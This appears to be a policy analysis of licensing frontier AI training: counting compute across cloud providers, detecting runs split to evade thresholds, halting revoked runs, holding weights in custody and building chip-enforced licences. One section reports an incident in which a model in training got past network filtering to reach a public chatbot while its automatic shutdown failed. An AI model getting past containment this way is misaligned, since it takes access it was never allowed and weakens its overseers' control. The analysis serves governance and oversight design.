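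Investigators could still see the hidden fields. A regulator in the country where the chips are could order the developer to reveal the salt and value behind any hash, and the original signature would prove that the field had been in the licence from the start.

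## Counting compute against the licensed limit across several cloud providers

Giving each operator a fixed share of the cap would avoid the need for a running total, but it is inflexible. The example licence instead sets one cap for the whole run, so somebody has to keep a total across both operators. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

**compute used = number of chips × sustained FLOP per second per chip × seconds**

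Over 120 days (10,368,000 seconds), this gives the first example's totals of 1.24×10^26 FLOP for operator A and 8.3×10^25 FLOP for operator B. Neither operator could tell from its own total that the run had passed its cap on day 116.

### What an operator can measure

Heim and colleagues call this work "compute accounting" and describe two ways to do it without reading the customer's code or data. An operator can estimate compute from its bills, which record how many chips a customer had and for how long. These are hard for customers to falsify, but the operator has to assume how fast the chips worked. It can also take measurements, such as counts of operations from the chips, traffic between machines, and electricity use. The operation count is an upper limit on the compute used by the licensed run, since some operations may belong to other work. Electricity use is a rougher guide because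 it isn't proportional to the number of operations.

The assumed speed causes most of the trouble. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. With the peak used earlier, 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second, those figures give about 1.6×10^26 FLOP. The difference hardly matters for their purpose of deciding which customers deserve attention, but it could determine whether a run had broken its licence.

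If the example's chips are H100s, they run at about 40% of peak. If both operators assumed 34%, their combined records would show only 1.74×10^26 FLOP after 120 days, so they would miss the breach even if they shared their records.

The number format can cause a larger error. An H100's peak speed is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a customer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could do up to twice the work for the same bill. The licence should probably count every operation equally, but an operator working from chip-hours would still need to know the format to estimate the number of operations.

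Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list estimating utilisation as an open research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want a method for predicting the best achievable utilisation and the chips' power draw from a description of the job and the cluster. Inspectors could then compare a company's declared compute with power meter readings. This would be especially useful where the developer owns the data centre and would otherwise be counting its own compute.

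Until such methods exist, the licence could set a fixed rate for converting chip-hours to FLOP. At 1.44×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, the example cap would be about 139 million chip-hours, and both sides could check the hours used against the cloud bills. A developer that got more FLOP from each chip-hour could do more training than the regulator intended. The regulator could prevent most of this by assuming 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, but it would then overcount the example run's compute by 48% and have to raise the cap to match. A separate rate for 8-bit work would require a reliable way to detect that work.

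### Three ways to keep one total

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable today, but notes that nobody combines them across providers and that they leave out companies' own data centres. The simplest remedy is for both operators to send regular reports to the regulator. With weekly reports, the example run could exceed its cap by 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 6%, before anyone noticed. With daily reports, the excess would be 0.9%, plus whatever the run uses while the regulator responds.

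A fixed reporting interval would work badly for faster clusters. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At 2×10^25 FLOP per run, the site could use up the example cap in 13 days. Operators could instead report each time a customer used another 1% of its cap.

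Alternatively, operators could draw allotments of compute from a central balance before using them. The regulator would subtract each allotment from the balance, so the operators' combined allotments could never exceed the cap. This resembles the compute tokens described earlier, but without the anonymity.

Signed receipts from the chips would let the regulator count the compute used instead of relying on the operator's estimate. Each chip could keep a running total that only goes up, and sign it every day together with the licence's serial number. The regulator would subtract each chip's previous total from its new one and add up the differences across chips. It should count any chip with a missing receipt as having run at full speed, since an operator could otherwise lower the total by leaving out some of the chips.

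*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (the O'Gara workshop report) lists secure meters and one-way counters among the components such reports might need, and treats physical tampering and privacy as unsolved problems. H100s already count their operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak against a dishonest owner because they were built for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari also cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

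| Method | Compute beyond the cap before anyone notices | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports | Up to 1.2×10^25 FLOP (6% of the cap) | Operators discover a breach only afterwards |
| Daily reports | Up to 1.7×10^24 FLOP (0.9%) | The same, on a smaller scale |
| Advance allotments | None, if the operators count correctly | Some of the balance may go unused |
| Signed receipts | Whatever the chips do between receipts | Chips cannot yet produce receipts that resist tampering |

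Receipts make the count more accurate, but somebody still has to combine them. The best arrangement for now is probably allotments based on billing records, with receipts replacing those records once the hardware is ready.

### How allotments would work

Suppose one unit is 10^24 FLOP, so the example licence has a cap of 200 units.

1. The regulator opens an account for licence 41 with a balance of 200.
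2. Before the run starts, operator A asks for 6 units and operator B for 4. The regulator subtracts 10 and sends each operator a signed, numbered allotment.
3. Each operator counts down as its chips work. Both allotments last about 5.8 days.
4. An operator with two days' supply left asks for its next allotment. If it has to repeat a request because the reply got lost, the regulator resends the same allotment and does not subtract it again.
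5. If the balance is too small, the regulator grants whatever remains.
6. An operator that runs out pauses the job.
7. An operator that stops early returns its unused units in a signed message, and the regulator adds them to the balance.

After 20 rounds, on day 116, the balance and both allotments reach zero and the run stops at its cap. Neither operator needs to know what the other has supplied.

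The drawback is that an operator may hold compute it can't use. For example, a power failure might stop operator B one day into its last allotment, when it still has 3.3 units. Operator A runs out on day 116. If operator B has returned its units, operator A can finish the run by day 119. If operator B is unreachable, the developer loses 1.7% of its cap.

Just after a new round of allotments, the two operators could hold 13.5 units between them, nearly 7% of the cap. Smaller allotments would tie up less of the cap but require more frequent requests. The two-day reserve is meant to keep the run going through an outage like the 33-hour ePhyto failure.

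Backing up the balance also takes more care than backing up a list of valid licences, which any number of servers can copy. A back-up server that missed the latest subtraction could grant the same units twice. It should therefore grant no new allotments until it has confirmed the balance, and operators can use their reserves in the meantime.

The closest published designs, such as Petrie's countdown licences, keep the remaining balance inside the chip. Ansari describes another Petrie design that spreads the countdown over many small security blocks. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

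### Detecting runs split to stay under a threshold

Allotments count only the compute a developer declares. A developer could try to avoid needing a licence by splitting a large training run into pieces that each look too small to need one. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. They consider pieces that run one after another, pieces that run at the same time on different accounts or providers, and training disguised as other work.

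Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training.
- Those providers can record each job's computation, speed and network traffic without seeing the customer's code.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body.
- Developers want to finish within about 18 months, so forcing them to take three years or more is good enough.

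The fourth is the least realistic today. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political.

The first algorithm classifies each job by comparing its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with a threshold for each. A job counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds or if the customer declares it as training. Any other job is "potentially training" if it reaches one or two thresholds, and not training if it reaches none.

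For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs of 10^24 or more. A thousand chips at the example speed would take 29 days to reach that level. A developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the screening level, and the speed or bandwidth test might still flag them.

The second algorithm looks for flagged jobs that could belong together:

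1. Collect one customer's flagged jobs over every possible period.
2. Add up the jobs that ran one after another.
3. Add up the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Repeat the sum for combinations of the two.
5. Send the customer for inspection if any total reaches 10^26, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it within about three years.

If a customer ran eight successive jobs of 1.5×10^25 each, for example, the total would be 1.2×10^26 and trigger an inspection.

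Seferis and Fist argue from scenarios like these and report no field test. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs, and expect the burden to be small because so few companies can afford frontier training. But the speed test could flag many more companies than that. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in three years takes only about 2,600 chips at the example speed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for almost 6,000 customers of that size.

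A shorter time limit would reduce the number of inspections. Epoch AI found economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If regulators used nine months instead of three years, the speed test would start at about 10,600 chips. But a developer determined to avoid a licence might accept a slower run.

Disguised training is harder to assess. Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add false activity to a job but can't remove the computation the job needs. That seems right for the number of operations, but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need less of it. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified types of AI job with 95% accuracy, but warn that the test conditions were unusually uniform and that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such software against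 customers who are trying to disguise their jobs.

The second algorithm also starts from one customer's identity. If a developer rented chips through several front companies, the providers would add up each company's jobs separately unless they already knew that the companies had the same owner. Regulators would do better to group customers by owner and source of payment before running the algorithm.

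### Training with little communication between sites

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for training that needs almost no communication between sites, because the pieces would look like unrelated jobs. They give the example of training a model's specialised parts, called experts, independently and combining them at the end. Splitting the training into many very small pieces would make it even harder to detect. Seferis and Fist propose watching research on such training closely and, if necessary, having the chips themselves attest to what they are doing.

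In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step. Low-communication methods let each site take many steps alone before sharing a compressed summary of what has changed. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut communication about 500-fold. They used four servers with eight chips each and trained models of at most about a billion parameters.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) later went much further in *Covenant-72B*, training a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The run used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, and they call it the largest of its kind. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. On several standard tests, the model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released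 in 2023.

The participants shared updates once every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than they would have by exchanging full updates at every step. I estimate from the compression settings that this still came to about 2 GB per participant per round, or around 130 GB a day.

That is far from zero. Seferis and Fist expected the traffic to remain detectable even after a thousandfold reduction, partly because the exchanges would happen at regular intervals.

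Regular timing may not last, though. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups of chips that train independently and send updates without waiting for one another, and reports results comparable to standard training. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, but used only about 2.6×10^22 FLOP in total.

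Large data centres can already share a training run with little loss of speed. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 km apart at over 96% of single-site speed, so a run split between operators A and B is quite plausible. But such sites exchange a lot of data, which both operators could measure.

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the public internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. The biggest active network it found ran at 9×10^17 FLOP per second, and would need three and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates, from a rough extrapolation, that a run spread across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run at one site to produce an equally good model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that many research papers on such training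 tested their methods only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods would work at the frontier.

The gap could narrow, because Epoch AI estimated that internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If internet runs kept growing at that pace from the size of Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would reach the example cap by about March 2028. Growth may already be slowing, since Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI had given three months earlier. Epoch AI doubts that these networks will gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade.

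Even these networks have central points that a regulator could reach. Every machine joins Agora through a single gatekeeper service, and the participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through one company's cloud storage. A licensing law could require whoever runs the gatekeeper to hold the licence and count the compute that participants contribute, although a network designed to avoid regulation could try to operate without a gatekeeper.

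## What happens when a licence expires or is revoked during training

When a regulator revokes a licence or the last allotment of compute runs out, the operator has to stop a job that is using thousands of chips. For an independent operator, stopping the chips is easier than deciding how quickly to do it and what should happen to the half-trained model.

### What a halted run leaves behind

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint contains the model's weights, the running averages used to calculate the next adjustment to them, and the run's place in the training data. Anyone who loads it onto enough chips can resume training from that point. For the model with 10^12 parameters used in earlier examples, the weights take up about 2 terabytes and a full checkpoint perhaps 14.

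A halt stops the model from improving but doesn't undo its training. The example run passes ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 6 and Belfield's figure for GPT-4 on day 12. If the regulator revoked the licence at the end of day 80, the developer would already have a model trained with 1.38×10^26 FLOP. This model would probably be somewhat weaker than a finished one trained with the same compute, because developers usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of a run to improve the results. But that last phase takes much less compute than the rest.

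### What a stoppage costs

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every hour. If the operator stops the job immediately, the developer loses up to an hour's work. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, slightly more than the price used earlier, an hour on 50,000 chips costs $125,000. If the operator waits for the next checkpoint, the run uses at most another 7.2×10^22 FLOP, or 0.04% of its cap. Software can often save a checkpoint on command, which would shorten the wait to minutes. Halting at a checkpoint is therefore a sensible default, except when the model may be doing harm or somebody may be copying it.

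Idle chips cost far more, at $42 million for 14 days, or about 12% of the cost of the whole run. The operator could rent them to someone else, but might then be unable to resume training on the day the regulator lifted a suspension.

A 14-day stoppage would also exceed the schedule's four spare days by ten. The developer could train for only 106 of the 120 days and would reach 92% of its cap. If a suspension turns out to be unjustified, the regulator should extend the end date by the time lost.

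### Four reasons to stop

A training run can lose its permission if the licence expires, the run exhausts the licence's cap, the regulator revokes the licence for a breach, or the issuing authority loses its recognition. The developer may be at fault only in the case of a breach, so a single halt procedure would be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others.

| Reason | Immediate halt | Halt at the next checkpoint | Grace period | Custody of the weights |
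|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expiry | Unnecessary | Yes, unless the developer has applied for an extension | A few days, within the original cap | None |
| Exhausted cap | Only if the operators failed to plan ahead | Yes, just before the balance reaches zero | None | None, but further training needs a new licence |
| Revocation for a breach | For danger, theft or a false identity | For less urgent breaches | None | Yes, until any appeal is over |
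| Removal of the issuing authority | Only if the licence itself appears false | If someone stole the authority's key or its officials sold licences | Until the licence ends, if the authority was merely careless | Only while another authority re-examines a suspect licence |

A grace period after ordinary expiry carries little risk because the cap still applies. If the example developer had lost ten days to hardware faults, it would have about 5% of its cap left on the end date and could use the remainder in six more days. Extensions should still be short because the risk assessment behind the regulator's approval becomes less reliable with time.

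A run that exhausts its cap should get no grace period, because any further training would exceed the limit that the licence exists to enforce. The operators can see the balance falling for days beforehand, so they can schedule the last checkpoint and stop without losing work.

Revocation requires more judgement than expiry, and an operator in another country is poorly placed to make that judgement, so the regulator's signed notice should include a code specifying the kind of halt. A late report might justify a halt at the next checkpoint, whereas evidence that the holder was a front company would justify stopping the job immediately. The regulator could also suspend a licence while it investigated. Because a suspension would cost $3 million a day, the regulator would need to investigate quickly and offer an equally quick appeal.

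### Keeping custody of the weights

Nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a file. A developer that expects to lose its licence could copy the weights first. Copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. After an urgent revocation, the operator should block outgoing transfers and freeze the stored checkpoints before it tells the developer. This won't recover copies the developer made during normal work, so custody of the weights has to begin at the start of training.

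The operator can encrypt each checkpoint with a key that is split between the developer and the regulator. Suppose the key is 58. The developer gets a random share, 91, and the regulator gets 67. The shares add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own share. While the licence is in force, the regulator's system would supply its share automatically whenever the developer needed to restart training. After a revocation it would stop doing so, and nobody could open the checkpoints held by the operator without the regulator's agreement.

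The regulator should not hold the weights itself, because a store of half-trained frontier models would attract spies, and some governments might be tempted to use the models. Splitting the key avoids this, though a third party should hold a spare copy of the regulator's share in case the regulator loses it.

This kind of encryption protects only saved files. The chips need unencrypted weights during training, so a developer with full control of the running job might still copy the weights from memory. If the developer owns the data centre, it also controls the storage, so the regulator would need inspectors or special hardware.

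### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

The best recent evidence on stopping frontier training comes from OpenAI, which stopped its own. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model was doing a search task in training, with its internet traffic sent to a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

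The example run would use only 0.09% of its compute cap in two and a half hours, but a thief could copy the weights five times in that period over the connection described above. A fast halt therefore matters more for security than for enforcing the cap.

OpenAI later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and carried out further simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Leaving the example run's 50,000 chips idle for those 11 days would have cost $33 million. On 23 October the company announced it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It planned to start a new run rather than resume the one that had caused the problem.

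OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the system goes down, so a failure can't leave jobs running unsupervised. The 35-second figure excludes the time people take to decide, and it applies to research jobs in which a model is producing output, including those that generate training material. It doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could stop a run that only adjusts weights.

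The decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the rules the company had adopted by August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An operator that suspects serious misuse but can't reach the regulator could follow the same rule. A mistaken one-hour pause of the example run would cost about $125,000.

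OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, after an earlier security incident. It restarted jobs one at a time as they met stricter security standards, and gave priority to safety research. If a licence were suspended, inspectors could similarly test the halted model before training resumed.

In both cases OpenAI wanted to stop and controlled the jobs. A developer that disputed a foreign regulator's decision would have less reason to cooperate, which is one reason to have an independent operator.

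### The continued-use clause for chips already installed

Export controls offer a precedent for changing the rules without switching off data centres. Some data centres may already have received advanced chips without the licence that companies with a Chinese ultimate parent need. In the guidance of 31 May 2026 described earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore said that, "until further notice", "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance if their activities otherwise complied with export rules.

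This avoided sudden shutdowns, but a data centre could not be sure that the clause covered it, or for how long. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the Bureau did not define "bona fide operators" or indicate when it might issue further guidance.

The clause would be a poor model for revocation after a breach. It better fits the removal of a careless issuing authority, since operators could keep accepting that authority's older licences. But an AI agreement would need to state exactly which training runs could continue and for how long.

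### Licences that the chips check

A developer that owns its data centre would have to enforce a revocation against itself. Chips that check their own licences could reduce this problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests them for chips exported to places where theft or smuggling is likely. It describes three components:

- The licence, like Petrie's countdown licences described earlier, allows one chip to do a set amount of work. It includes the chip's identity number, so that nobody can use it on another chip.
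- The meter measures the work. Petrie's counts clock cycles, but a meter could also count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, or energy. Measuring several of these would make it harder to cheat by tampering with one.
- The throttle takes effect when the licence runs out. It could stop the chip or restrict a single function, such as memory transfers.

Parts of this already exist. Many computers have Secure Boot, which prevents them from starting if their basic software lacks a valid signature. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. Neither system had to withstand a government determined to train a forbidden model.

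A chip licence also covers much less than a training licence. If each of the 50,000 chips in the example run needed a new licence every week, the run would require about 857,000 licences. Officials could not gather to sign each one with an offline key, but the regulator could combine each week's licences in a Merkle tree, like the one used for transparency logs, and sign only the root. Each chip would then need the signature and a 512-byte proof made up of 16 hashes.

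The sealed design by Petrie and colleagues, called flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), could be more selective because a second processor in the enclosure can monitor all data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. That processor could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips could read them. A developer that lost its licence might still have the files but could not use them on unapproved chips, which would solve much of the custody problem.

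### Why withholding a renewal works better than a stop message

Petrie and colleagues consider withholding renewal the only reliable way to stop a chip remotely. An owner can block a stop message, but blocking all messages also blocks the renewals, so the chip still stops.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. Petrie and colleagues' reasoning implies that only automatic shutdown would work against an owner who wanted to continue training.

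The argument seems right, but it assumes that the owner can't tamper with the meter or the throttle. With weekly licences, the switch could take up to seven days to work, far too slow for an incident like OpenAI's. Daily licences would be quicker, but then a 33-hour failure at the issuer, like the one in the ePhyto system, could stop every licensed chip. An independent operator can stop a job within minutes, so chip licences would be better used as a backstop where the operator is unwilling or is the same company as the developer.

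### Readiness and tampering

Chips with these protections are not ready. Petrie and colleagues expect that it could take several years to achieve very high physical security and develop the verification methods, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that some of its hardware mechanisms can't yet be deployed. Early versions might use modified network equipment protected by locks, seals and cameras. A licensing scheme that started soon would therefore depend on operators to comply, and chips without the new protections would remain in use for years.

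How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who would spend little and fear being caught, those who would spend heavily but still fear being caught, and those who don't care whether they are caught. A commercial cloud provider with a reputation to protect probably belongs in the first group. A government that had seized a data centre could belong in the last, and would have the time and equipment to take chips apart.

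Besides erasing its keys, a chip that detected tampering might permanently disable itself by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the processor that checks licences, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The fuses could still blow by accident, and if that happened to one chip in a thousand each year, a site with 50,000 chips would lose 50 a year.

### Mistaken shutdowns and the issuer's power

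Software errors could also stop lawful work. Even if each chip's weekly renewal had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the example run would have a 58% chance of at least one failure. In ordinary training, one stopped chip can halt the rest. Large clusters already have spare chips for such faults, so a single failure would cause only a short delay. A bad update or an outage at the issuer would be much worse, because it could stop all 50,000 chips at once.

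The issuer could also stop training deliberately. If a country depended on imported chips, a foreign government might be able to shut down its research and businesses by withholding a signature. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. Requiring several rival states to approve the rules would help. Chips could also be made to accept only licences that appear in a public log, which would let outsiders see whom the issuer had favoured, but not why a developer had received no licence.

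A simpler safeguard is to have the chips only report what they have done and let people decide whether to stop them. Petrie and colleagues say this would give governments no new coercive power. Without an off-switch, however, this approach would suit independent data centres better than those owned by a developer that might refuse to stop.

Their compromise is to let a chip without a current licence keep running under a simple set of baseline rules. These rules might allow small clusters and certain kinds of work that nobody could ever forbid. Withholding a licence would then end frontier training without disabling a hospital's or a university's computers.

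The choice of baseline would matter a lot. If it allowed clusters of 1,000 chips at the example speed, one cluster would need 289 days to reach ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and almost 16 years to reach the example cap. Someone could try to combine many small clusters using the low-communication methods described earlier, so the rules would also need to limit traffic between clusters.

A baseline would do less to restrict a model that already exists. The 2 terabytes of weights from the halted run would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, so even a small permitted cluster could run the model. To prevent that, the baseline would have to exclude models from revoked runs, and the chips could enforce that exclusion only if they had encrypted the weights from the start.
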